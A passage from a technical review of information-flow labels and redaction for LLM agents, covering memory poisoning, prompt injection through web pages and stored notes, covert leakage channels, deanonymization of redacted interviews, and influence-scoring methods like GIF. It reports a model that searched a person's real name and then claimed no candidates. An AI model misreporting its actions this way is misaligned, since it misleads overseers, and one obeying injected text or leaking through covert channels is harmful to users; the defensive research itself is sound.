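Fei and colleagues solve this by letting the agent continue from the summary while the component that grants permissions reads only the user's original messages. The program attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and refuses all calls if any message is missing, altered or out of order. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent read the summary. In effect, the method redacts text without a trusted label, but only for the permission decision. It does not help when the user asks the agent to take the account number from a document, because the user's messages then don't contain the number.

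Even without an attacker, a summary can also include a permission that the agent does not have. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on office and coding tasks, with a separate record of what they were allowed to do. In a set of new tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's contained this error. Across several sets, 18 of 42 such summaries came after someone had given an approval and then withdrawn it.

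Chu then restarted the agents from the same point with the false sentences replaced by neutral text. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The larger comparison was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence. Labels would not catch this error if the approval, its withdrawal and the summary were all trusted. The program would need to keep permissions in a separate record and check that record instead of the model's account of them.

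### Memory across sessions

Stored notes extend these problems from one conversation to the next. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) simulated 300 users over 80 sessions each. Early on, memory sometimes reduced leakage, partly because sessions were shorter and users typed less. By the later sessions, every model tested leaked more private information with memory than without it, and the gap generally grew over time. A short test could therefore miss the increase. Filtering reduced both the leakage and the quality of the assistant's work.

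*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that memory systems offer limited support for tracing the origin of stored items. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an attack can exploit this. The agent reads a stranger's text and stores a note that leaves out the source and the malicious wording but keeps the part that triggers an action in a later task.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies the join rule to trust, so a note is no more trusted than its least trusted source. The program determines each source from the channel it arrived on, not from its wording. A stored item can gain authority only if enough independent trusted parties support it or the user approves the specific action. An automated check of a model of this system found no violations in any of its 3,270 reachable states. This supports the design but does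 not show that real software assigns every source correctly.

*SPA* (August 2026) is an agent system that carries labels from one query to the next. Its planner, a language model, writes a complete plan for each query before any tool runs. A checker then computes labels for every step, including conditional steps, and rejects the plan if information would flow to a tool that isn't allowed to receive it. If the plan passes, ordinary code runs it without returning any results to the planner.

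After a successful query, *SPA* stores each resulting value with its label and a description of what the value represents. A later planner sees only the description, which an earlier planner wrote before the value existed. If a new plan needs the value, the program retrieves it with its original label. A separate model without tools may summarise the value or extract information from it, but its output inherits the labels of everything that model read.

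Suppose the assistant stores the account number from the supplier's web page on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. The planner's input shows that an account number is stored, so the planner can refer to it without reading the page. The checker then rejects the plan because an untrusted value would reach the payment tool. This stops the attack, but it would also stop a payment to a genuine account number.

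*SPA* tested this on AgentDojo and on a version that splits the same 97 tasks into several queries. The table compares the system with its label checks off and on.

| Measure | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Single-query tasks completed without an attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Multi-query tasks completed without an attack | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Successful attacks, single query | 0.4% | 0.0% |
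| Successful attacks, multiple queries | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Later queries that retrieved an available earlier result | 95.4% | 89.9% |

The last row shows that a planner can usually reuse results without reading them. Strict labels reduce the number of completed tasks because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information, and *SPA* rejects such plans without letting the user approve them.

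The attack results provide less evidence about the labels. Attacks rarely succeeded even with the checks off, because the planner never read tool results in the same query. When the researchers let later planners read stored values, the success rate rose only to 0.6%. The benchmark's injected instructions were not designed to wait for a later query, so they test delayed attacks only weakly, as *SPA* acknowledges. At least two of the successes counted with the checks on came from runs in which the checker had rejected the plan.

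A missing result may also carry some influence. *SPA* stops a query if a tool fails or returns data in the wrong form, and stores results only after a query succeeds. If a supplier made its page unreadable on Monday, Tuesday's planner would find no account number. This reveals or changes very little, but a system that allows it would fail a strict noninterference test.

### Whether inspecting the text is enough

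It would be convenient to let a second model read each summary or note and remove its restrictions if it looked harmless. For untrusted data, Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any such check. Let p_L be the chance that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record and p_A the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, with no separate evidence of who wrote it, then

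p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P_L and P_A give to the same event. If the attacker imitates legitimate records perfectly and the surrounding text is no different, the distance is zero, and the system must accept forged account numbers exactly as often as genuine ones, however good its model is. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, similarly concludes that checking a note's wording cannot recover a source that the memory system has discarded.

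A text can reveal private data without containing it. Suppose a model protects a one-digit code by never giving that digit when someone asks for a random one, and picks the other nine equally often. No single reply looks suspicious, but after 50 replies there is a more than 97% chance that all nine other digits have appeared, leaving the code as the only missing digit.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that commercial models can leak a secret through replies to harmless tasks. They put a secret number in the context, told the model to protect it, and gave it harmless tasks. All eight models refused to state the number when asked directly. The researchers then trained small models to guess it from the harmless replies. With the most favourable prompts, they recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6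 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. Models with a stronger tendency to avoid the protected number leaked more.

The method works only if the attacker knows how long the number is and the instructions tell the model which value to protect. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four digits or more. But the researchers also tested personal facts, such as health conditions, that Opus 4.6 had in its context during routine writing tasks. Their trained classifier detected these facts better than a model that simply read the text. The gap between true and false detection rates was 32 percentage points for the classifier and 6 for the other model.

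An agent can also leak information through what it leaves undone, which a reader checking only the text can miss. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes an attacker who shares a document containing both real and invented private records and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent deletes the invented records but refuses to touch the real ones, so the attacker learns which are real even though the agent has written nothing that a filter could remove.

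An inspector can catch a copied price limit or an obvious instruction, so inspection is a useful extra check, but passing it is not a safe reason to lower a label. If the assistant wrote a note while the ledger record was in its input, the program should keep the note private, even if it looks harmless, unless someone deliberately declassifies it and accepts the risk.

Hidden information can also pass from one model to another through training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained another copy of the original model on them. The copy then also preferred owls, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting models.

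This result may not apply to an agent that reads a summary, because training changes a model's weights and reading does not. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead, they did not see the same effect. The experiments with secret numbers are more relevant to text that a model only reads, because they show that a secret in a model's context can affect the words it writes even when no reader would notice.

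## Inferring removed content from what remains

Suppose the redactor removes the ledger record and everything the model wrote using it, the placeholders reveal nothing, and the program chose the label without reading private text. The email to the supplier then doesn't depend on the record. But it may still reveal the record's contents, because the model can infer the same information from other messages or from its training.

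### An email that reveals a note the model never read

Suppose the ledger contains a private note that the company will stop buying from this supplier at the end of the year. The user, who knows this, asks the assistant to request a closing statement of all invoices. The company has also published a call for bids on the same goods. Both the request and the call for bids carry the label (trusted, public).

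Before seeing either clue, an outsider might put the chance that the company is leaving at 10%. Each clue is more likely if the company is leaving than if it is staying.

| Clue | Chance if the company is leaving | Chance if it is staying |
|---|---|---|
| Call for bids | 80% | 20% |
| Request for a closing statement | 60% | 10% |

If the clues are otherwise unrelated, both appear in 48% of cases when the company is leaving and in 2% when it is staying. By Bayes' rule,

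Pr(leaving | both clues) = (0.10 × 0.48) / (0.10 × 0.48 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 73%.

A model can draw the same conclusion. Suppose it thanks the supplier for its past service in 30% of emails when it has read both clues, and never otherwise. Noninterference holds exactly, because the redactor removes the note and the rate with these two clues is therefore 30% whether the ledger records that the company is leaving, that it is staying, or neither.

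The supplier can still learn something. If it missed the call for bids, a request for a closing statement alone would raise its estimate to 40%. If the email also thanks the supplier for past service, the estimate can rise to 73%, because the model writes those words only after reading both clues.

Write P for the permitted text, S for the private text, F for the private fact and Y for the output. The two claims are then

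Pr(Y | P, S) = Pr(Y | P, S′), so the output does not depend on the private text, and

Pr(F | Y) = Pr(F), so the output does not reveal the fact.

The first equation keeps P the same on both sides. In practice, P and S vary together because the same plans lead people to write both. Redaction still ensures that the output can't contain more information about F than P does, if the model knows about F only from P.

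### Why this is a labelling problem

The redactor followed the labels correctly, but the program had wrongly labelled the request public because the user wrote it and it quoted nothing from the ledger. The user knew what the note said when writing the request.

The join can't correct this mistake, because the join of two public labels is public. No rule for combining labels can make two public messages private as a pair, so someone has to relabel one of them. If the request is relabelled (trusted, private), the program asks the user before it sends the email. Relabelling the call for bids instead would keep it out of the model's input, but the supplier could still find it online.

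### Nondeducibility

A different goal, nondeducibility, concerns what an observer can work out. Sutherland, Perlo and Varadarajan (2003), in *Deducibility security with dynamic level assignments*, trace the definition to a 1986 conference paper by David Sutherland. Lecture slides from Purdue University, *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, explain that his model treats each possible run of a system as a possible world. The system is secure if no observation lets the observer rule out a private value that was possible beforehand:

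if Pr(s) > 0 and Pr(o) > 0, then Pr(s | o) > 0,

for every private value s and observation o.

Nondeducibility is not always a stronger requirement than noninterference. *A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (2014) proves that noninterference implies a version of nondeducibility in which the observer may learn whatever the permitted inputs disclose. Nondeducibility is stronger if it also covers what those inputs disclose and if the possible worlds exclude combinations of inputs that never occur. Suppose the company requests closing statements only from suppliers it is leaving. A supplier that receives a request can then infer that the company is leaving. Noninterference still holds, because it compares the real ledger with one that would never accompany such a request.

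The original example passes this test, because a 73% chance of leaving doesn't rule out staying. *Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling* (2016) notes the same weakness in a related definition, under which an observer may still infer which private inputs are probable. For a model that samples its replies, the stronger goal must therefore be the probabilistic one, Pr(F | Y) = Pr(F).

Nondeducibility can also hold while someone deliberately sends a secret. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes an example by Wittbold and Johnson. A system shows a random bit x to a private user, who then chooses a bit y. The public observer sees only whether x and y differ. Either value of y fits either observation, so the observer can't deduce y. But the private user can send a 0 by choosing y equal to x, and a 1 by choosing the opposite. Wittbold and Johnson therefore required that no observation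 rule out any strategy the private user might follow.

An assistant that had to meet the probabilistic goal for every private fact could do very little, since almost any useful email hints at one. A developer can instead list the facts that matter most and test how well a model guesses them from the permitted text alone. The test doesn't use the ledger, so its result can't leak the ledger's contents. It covers only the listed facts, and a real observer may have information that the test model lacks.

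### How much survives ordinary redaction

In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measure what a reader can still infer after a model has redacted a text. They collected 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. With a language model's help, two expert annotators produced 187 security policies and 8,053 propositions, which are small pieces of information that a reader can infer from a text. For example, if someone writes that they attended a meeting at a company, a proposition might be that they work there.

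Each policy makes some propositions sensitive. The security score is the share of sensitive propositions that the reader, GPT-4.1-mini, can no longer infer after redaction. The utility score is the share of the other propositions that it can still infer.

The researchers tested eleven models. In the masking test, a model deleted words and phrases that matched the policy. In the rewriting tests, it rewrote the whole text once or twice to comply.

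| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, range across all models | 35.9% to 51.6% | 72.8% to 85.1% |
| One rewrite, Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Two rewrites, Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| One rewrite, GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Two rewrites, GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

With every model, masking left about half or more of the sensitive propositions inferable. Even the most secure result in the table left almost a fifth of them inferable, and it lost more than 60% of the harmless information.

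Jeon and colleagues' measurement is closer to an upper bound on security than the practical lower bound they call it, because a stronger reader, or one with outside knowledge, could infer more than GPT-4.1-mini did. GPT-4.1-mini made few errors, missing 1.45% of propositions that the original texts supported and accepting 2.62% after the researchers removed the supporting evidence. It may also have been trained on the Enron and Clinton emails and recalled redacted content, which would make the scores look worse than they should.

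These percentages don't carry over to label-based redaction, which removes whole messages without interpreting them. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-nano's security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2% when it redacted each text piece by piece, without seeing what came later. This is closer to an agent's situation, because an agent program also labels each message on arrival. The user's request might look harmless on Monday and become revealing on Thursday, when the company publishes its call for bids.

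Other studies report much better results, mainly because they test something easier. *PRvL* (2025) finds high accuracy and minimal leakage when models redact personal identifiers, such as names and account numbers. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered fewer than 10% of the removed tokens when it tried to fill in the removed passages. But a reader can recover a fact without its original wording. For example, a supplier could correctly infer that the company is leaving without being able to reproduce a single sentence of the note.

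### Rebuilding a procedure from a redacted trace

Redacted text can also reveal a private method. Companies sometimes publish an agent's trace (the record of its reasoning, tool calls and results) so that others can check its work. If the agent followed private instructions, such as a formula for valuing a company, a reader may be able to reconstruct them from the redacted trace.

*REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) tested this on 75 long tasks with 154 sets of private instructions, called skills. Other agents read the published traces and tried to reuse their contents by writing a new skill from them, refining skills using several agents, or retrieving similar traces as examples. The table shows the average progress through each task's checks, across six combinations of model and agent software.

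| What the agent received | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 68.0% | 51.3% |
| The private skill itself | 76.5% | 63.5% |
| Skill written from original traces | 73.5% | 57.8% |
| Skill written from redacted traces | 67.5% | 56.1% |
| Skill refined by several agents, original traces | 73.7% | 61.8% |
| Skill refined by several agents, redacted traces | 66.3% | 49.9% |

The three methods recovered 45% to 67% of the skill's benefit from the original traces. With redacted traces, none of them recovered any benefit on average.

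The results on hard tasks are less reassuring. A skill written from the original traces raised progress by 6.5 percentage points compared with no skill, and one written from redacted traces still raised it by 4.8. With this method, redaction therefore removed only about a quarter of the benefit on the tasks where private knowledge matters most. Xu and colleagues also report that 29.4% of the protected items, such as thresholds and tool choices, remained in the redacted traces, so readers may have copied some of the recovered information rather than inferred it.

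The redaction worked much better when the rewriting model had a list of the protected items. With Claude Opus 4.6, a newly written skill still transferred 51.6% of the benefit after a general rewrite, but after a rewrite guided by the list, the agent did worse than with no skill. Guidance requires the rewriter to read the private skill, so under the join rule the rewritten trace is private too. Publishing the trace declassifies it, and whether that is safe depends on the rewriter's judgement.

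### Identifying people from anonymised text

The clearest evidence that models can infer removed content comes from attempts to identify people in anonymised text. In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works.

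Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, named nine of 33 scientists from the same collection, although they could not fully verify the matches. They also tested their method on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. After they removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, an agent correctly identified 226 of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their real names probably take less care to hide, so the success rate would likely be lower for people who want to stay anonymous.

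Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided unverified matches by generating 822 interviews from public information about real people. They then selected 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified, and compared several defences. The table gives the average success rate across twelve model configurations.

| Defence | People correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar entities | 62.0% |
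| Mask entities and paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that resemble those used in earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Tell the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

After entity masking, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a time period. False details misled many models, but some labeled the contradictions as transcription errors and still output the right name.

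The instruction not to identify anyone affected the final answers more than the steps before them. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already returned it. In one case, the model put the person's real name in two search queries and then reported no candidates. A search query is a tool call, so the search service had already received the name. Under label-based redaction, if the model had inferred the name from public text alone, the query would be labeled public and the program would send it without asking.

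The people in this test had described themselves publicly on Reddit, and Wen and Li warn against treating the percentages as estimates for the general population.

### Facts in the model's weights

Without web search, three openly available models identified 15% to 28% of the 822 interview subjects. When given search, two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, often searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it. When Wen and Li reran those cases without search, the models still gave the right name about 80% of the time.

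The names came from what the models had learned in training, and a redactor that edits only the history can't remove that knowledge. If a model was trained on a news report about the company's plans, it may mention those plans in an email even after the redactor removes the ledger note. The email doesn't depend on the note, so noninterference still holds.

The single-call argument compares two ledgers using the same model M, so it doesn't apply if the company trained the model on its own ledger. In that case, each version of the ledger produces a different model, and the two models can write different emails from identical text. The private record can therefore reach the output through training, which breaks noninterference for the system as a whole.

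Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, extended the definition to cover this case. Let D be all the data the system holds, U a group of users, and D_U the documents that every member of U may read. For any question x and any set of answers A, the system f must satisfy

if D_U = D′_U, then Pr(f(x, D, U) ∈ A) = Pr(f(x, D′, U) ∈ A).

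A document that some member of the group may not read must therefore have no effect on any answer's probability, even through training.

### Training by access level

One way to meet this definition is to train a separate model for each group of users on the documents that group may read. This quickly becomes impractical, because n users can form almost 2ⁿ groups and every change of permissions requires retraining. Wutschitz and colleagues favour retrieval, in which developers train one model on public data and the program adds relevant documents that the group may read to the model's input. A change of permissions takes effect at the next question.

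Researchers tested retrieval and separately trained models by having GPT-3 predict the abstracts of scientific articles, with co-authors as the groups. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Given the first tenth of each abstract from the publisher Elsevier, the public model scored 10.9, and a model trained on every article, regardless of permissions, scored 10.6. Adding passages from the authors' other articles lowered the public model's score to 9.71. On a sample of 50 abstracts, retrieval did about as well as or better than separately trained models.

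Retrieval adds text to every prompt, and some material, such as a company's writing style, is easier for a model to learn through training. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the training data into security domains and trains a small module, or expert, on each. When a user asks a question, the program selects a few relevant experts from the domains that user may access and combines their predictions. Fifty domains need 50 experts, whereas a separate model for every combination of permissions could require more than a quadrillion models.

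Choosing experts can leak information in the same way as RTBAS's screener. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, the component that chooses experts is trained on all the data, so its choice can reveal something about forbidden domains even when it picks only permitted experts. Tiwari and colleagues designed three selection methods to prevent this. One of them, as they describe it, still appears to allow leaks, because it sorts all domains into clusters in advance, including those the user may not access, and later considers only experts from the closest cluster. A change in a forbidden domain could therefore move a permitted expert to another cluster and change the answer. The other two methods don't use these clusters.

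On 50 Reddit communities, this design reduced GPT-2's perplexity by about 38% when the user could access every domain, compared with 48% for a model trained on everything together. With access to one domain, the reduction was 11.5%. Response time rose by at most 1.9%, but only because three experts ran in parallel on three processors. GPT-2 was an old, small model, so these figures are weak evidence of how the design would affect a current one.

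Several later systems also divide knowledge between modules. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes PermissionedLLMs, which trains add-on modules for groups of records that require the same credentials, and AdapterSwap, which gives each access level its own module. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) argues that broad domains such as finance don't capture the finer roles within them. For example, a clerk and a finance director may need access to different parts of the same ledger.

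Other researchers have moved away from separate modules. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is hard to separate from general ability without damaging the model, and instead controls the model's internal activations while it runs. This method leaves the restricted knowledge in the weights and has to suppress it, so the simple argument for noninterference no longer applies. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) points out that developers who publish a model would have to withhold the restricted modules and distribute them securely. It proposes instead one shared set of weights that authorised users rearrange with a key.

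Separate modules still depend on correct labels. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), which uses secret keys to unlock modules, states that its method controls which module answers but not what that module has learned. If someone files the ledger with the public documents before training, the public module learns from it. Correcting the label afterwards doesn't undo that, so the company has to retrain the module. With retrieval, correcting the label keeps the ledger out of the next public answer.

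## Keeping the text but dropping its label

Redaction protects a message by hiding it from the model, so the model loses anything useful in it. Influence-based labelling instead lets the model read the whole history. The program then estimates which messages affected the output and joins only their labels. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant writes to the supplier with the ledger record in its input. If the program estimates that the record did not affect the email, the email gets the label (untrusted, public) and goes out without approval.

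The two designs differ in what happens when the estimate is wrong. If RTBAS overlooks the ledger record, the model may lack useful information. With influence-based labelling, the record is still in the input while the model writes the email. A low score means only that the program measured little effect, so information from the record could still reach the supplier.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that how labels should pass through a language model is an unsolved problem, and that for now an output must carry the labels of all its inputs. It suggests three lines of research: estimating how much information an output carries about each input, removing or changing an input and measuring the effect, and analysing the model's internals. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* cites influence-based labelling as an answer to label creep but does not rely on it. Its system tracks labels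 conservatively, then gives a second model every record that may have affected an output, to look for paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references.

### Searching for a smaller context

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, measure influence by taking documents away. Let x be the prompt, C the documents in the model's input, and y the model's answer. For a label L′, write C|L′ for the documents whose labels flow to L′. The label L′ passes the test if

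U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. The utility U is the negative of perplexity. If the model gives the n tokens of y the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n), which equals 1 when the model is certain of every token. In effect, the test checks whether the same answer would have been almost as likely without the more restricted documents.

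The full procedure has five steps.

1. The model answers from the full context.
2. The program starts at the join of all the labels and tries the labels just below it. For each one, it removes the documents that do not flow to that label and computes the perplexity of the original answer again.
3. If the perplexity has risen by no more than λ, the search continues downwards from that label. Otherwise, it abandons that branch.
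4. The search returns the least restrictive labels that passed. There can be several, such as (trusted, private) and (untrusted, public), and the application has to pick one.
5. The model writes a new answer from the documents that the chosen label permits, and the program releases this answer with that label.

Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the search always ends, and that it finds every minimal label if adding documents never lowers the utility. With real models, irrelevant documents can lower the utility, so the search may miss some labels in practice.

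The number of labels limits how many model calls the program needs. With only "public" and "private", the program has to score the answer once more and then generate the new one. If every document has its own label, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents. Fourteen documents have 16,384 possible combinations. When the labels form a single scale, the program can save time by putting the least restricted documents first. Each smaller context is then the beginning of a larger one, so the server can reuse its cache.

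A second version uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which keeps the documents outside the prompt. It stores a numerical representation of each position in the documents with the token that followed, looks up the positions most similar to the current text, and turns their next tokens into a distribution p_kNN. The final prediction mixes this with the model's own:

p(y | x, C) = γ · p_kNN(y | x, C) + (1 − γ) · p_LM(y | x).

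Removing a document changes only the first term, so the whole search needs just one additional model call.

### How well the search works

The first test used 64 questions about the social security numbers and birth dates of invented people. Each question came with 14 documents with different labels, and some answers could be put together from more than one set of documents. The table shows how often each method found exactly the right set of minimal labels.

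| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Search with documents in the prompt | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Search with the nearest-neighbour model | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| Asking the model which documents it used | 1.6% | 12.7% |

News articles were harder. Of 3,465 questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable articles, 647 had an answer that should have had a less restrictive label than the join. The 7B model found that label in 57% of those cases and the 70B model in 39%. When the search lowered a label, it dropped one that the answer needed in 23% of cases with the 7B model and 19% with the 70B model.

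The abstract's figure of a more permissive label in over 85% of cases comes from a much smaller test. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 conversations between a user and an agent, and a more permissive label was possible in 20 of them. The search found it in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the larger model which documents it had used takes much less computation and worked in 16, three fewer than the search with the same model.

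The results also depend heavily on λ. Accuracy fell sharply when λ was too high or too low, and the best value was much higher for news articles than for the invented records. A developer would therefore have to tune λ on examples that resemble the agent's real work. Siddiqui and colleagues published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but their experiments use Llama-2, a model family from 2023, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the search would be with current models.

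### Which answer the program releases

The method's security depends on the new answer in step 5. Suppose the assistant writes a 20-token reply about invoice 417. The model is certain of 19 tokens with or without the ledger record. It gives the other token, "paid", a probability of 99% with the record and 10% without it. Removing the record raises the perplexity only from 1.0005 to 1.12, because perplexity averages over the whole reply. The agent test used a tolerance of λ = 0.2, at which the search would drop the private label from a reply that states what the ledger contains.

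If the program released this reply, the supplier would learn that the company has paid. Instead, the model writes a new reply without the record. It writes "paid" 10% of the time and, say, "open" 90% of the time, whatever the ledger shows. The new reply reveals nothing about the ledger, but it will probably be wrong.

Only the discarded draft benefits from the full context, so the method is closer to redaction than its name suggests. A developer who skipped step 5 to avoid a model call would get the draft's better answer, but without the guarantee.

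Siddiqui and colleagues argue that mistakes in the search cannot affect safety, even when an attacker has written some of the documents, because the released answer depends only on documents that flow to L′. This argument has the same gap as the one for RTBAS, because the program chose L′ after reading everything.

In the example, a tolerance of 0.1 would expose the ledger. When the invoice is open, the draft almost always says "open". Removing the record then raises the perplexity by only 0.005, so the search lowers the label and the reply goes out at once. When the company has paid, removing the record raises the perplexity by 0.12, which exceeds the tolerance, so the label stays private and the program holds the reply. The supplier can tell the two cases apart by whether the reply arrives. With a tolerance of 0.2, both labels would be public and the leak would disappear, so a stricter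 tolerance is not always safer.

If the required output label is known in advance, the program doesn't need the search. Siddiqui and colleagues note that it can simply retrieve the documents that flow to that label. This is the case when the assistant writes to the supplier, because the email tool's limit is (untrusted, public). The search is more useful when nobody knows where an answer will go, for example when a company stores answers for other employees to reuse.

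As a side effect, a trusted document can remove an untrusted label by repeating what the untrusted document says. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as a benefit. If a university's IT administrator confirms a command that the model found on an unknown website, the model no longer needs the website to produce the answer. The bookkeeping assistant could pay a new account number once the company's own records also listed it. But the search cannot distinguish a number that a colleague verified from one that a colleague copied from the supplier's page.

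An attacker can also block useful work by adding distracting text. If the text changes the model's first answer enough, no smaller context will make that answer likely, and the label stays at its most restrictive.

### Measuring the effect of small changes

Štorek and colleagues developed Geometric Information Flow (GIF), which estimates how much a small change to one stretch of the input would alter the model's next token. GIF leaves all the text in place and does not require a second answer.

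A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. GIF adds a random vector U to the embeddings of one span, such as the ledger record, and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Each coordinate of U has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ. The flow from the span to the next token Y is the mutual information I(U; Y), the average amount that Y reveals about U. It is zero when Y has the same distribution for every value of U.

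The exact value would require averaging the model's output over all possible perturbations. GIF approximates it from three matrices, computed at the original text:

- J, the Jacobian, contains the rates at which the model's final internal state changes as the span's embeddings change.
- W converts that internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
- F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly small changes in those scores affect the token probabilities p.

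Together they give

M = JᵀWᵀFWJ and GIF = ½ log det(I + τM).

For a small perturbation u, ½uᵀMu approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. The GIF formula gives the exact mutual information of a simpler, linear channel with Gaussian noise and the same M.

The guarantee, which Štorek and colleagues call local soundness, is

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) stands for an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof has three steps. It first compares each perturbed distribution with the original one instead of with their average, which can only raise the estimate. It then replaces the divergence with the quadratic approximation, whose average is (τ/2) times the trace of M. Finally, it replaces this amount with GIF, which differs from it only by a term of order τ².

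Štorek and colleagues checked the proof with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematics, but they state that this check does not verify any deployed model. The theorem assumes that the model's behaviour is nearly linear close to the original text.

Computing M exactly takes far too long for a large model, so the software estimates its trace from a few random probes. On 150 output tokens, the crudest estimate ranked the input tokens in almost the same order as the exact calculation (rank correlation 0.957).

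### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the ledger contains one word about invoice 417, and the model represents that word by a single number x. The model writes "settled" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ) and "pending" otherwise. The matrices then reduce to one number, M = 4p(1 − p). The table uses τ = 0.01, which means a typical perturbation of 0.1.

| Word in the ledger | x | Chance of "settled" | M | GIF |
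|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unclear" | 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.0072 bits |
| "paid" | 3 | 99.75% | 0.0099 | 0.00007 bits |
| "open" | −3 | 0.25% | 0.0099 | 0.00007 bits |

At x = 0, the true mutual information is about 0.0071 bits, just below GIF, as the theorem leads one to expect.

When the ledger contains "paid", the score is a hundred times lower. Moving x from 3 to 3.1 or 2.9 hardly changes the reply, because the chance of "settled" is already 99.75%. But replacing "paid" with "open" lowers that chance to 0.25%. If the supplier considers both words equally likely, one reply reveals about 0.975 bits about which one the ledger contains, over ten thousand times the score.

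This is consistent with the theorem, which covers perturbations that shrink towards zero. Exchanging the two words moves x by 6, sixty times the typical perturbation. Changing a secret or an instruction always involves such a jump, because text consists of separate tokens and the points between their embeddings usually correspond to no word. Noninterference concerns arbitrary changes to the prompt, which Štorek and colleagues say they do not study.

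More generally, the score tends to fall as the model becomes certain of the next token, because F approaches zero. A model that copies a secret with complete confidence could therefore produce a very low score. Ranking the spans instead of using their absolute scores avoids part of this problem, because F is the same for every span at a given output token. But a ranking doesn't show whether the top span has enough influence to matter, or whether a span near the bottom is safe to ignore.

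Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that turns a user's private notes into a public comment, which names a neighbour but leaves out the address. GIF gives the address a score of zero, while an attention-based measure gives it 9%. They describe GIF's result as certifying zero flow. The zero score fits the text of the comment, but it can't rule out that a different address would have led the model to write something else.

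### How well the scores find violations

The researchers tested GIF on three benchmarks with six open-weight models. AgentDojo and MSB (a benchmark for attacks through tool connections) test prompt injection, and AgentDAM tests whether agents disclose private data on websites. For each action, such as a tool call, GIF ranked the input tokens by influence. The score for a run was the share of top-ranked tokens that the benchmark had marked in advance as part of the injected instruction or the private data.

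They compared GIF with their own reimplementation of RTBAS's attention method. The table shows the average AUROC, which is the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Benchmark | GIF, top 5 tokens | Attention, top 5 | GIF, top 50 | Attention, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
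| AgentDAM | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF did better on average in every column, but not with every model. On AgentDojo with Gemma 4 31B, the attention method scored 0.94 with the top 50 tokens, and GIF scored 0.80. The comparison covers only the ranking of tokens, not RTBAS's redactor.

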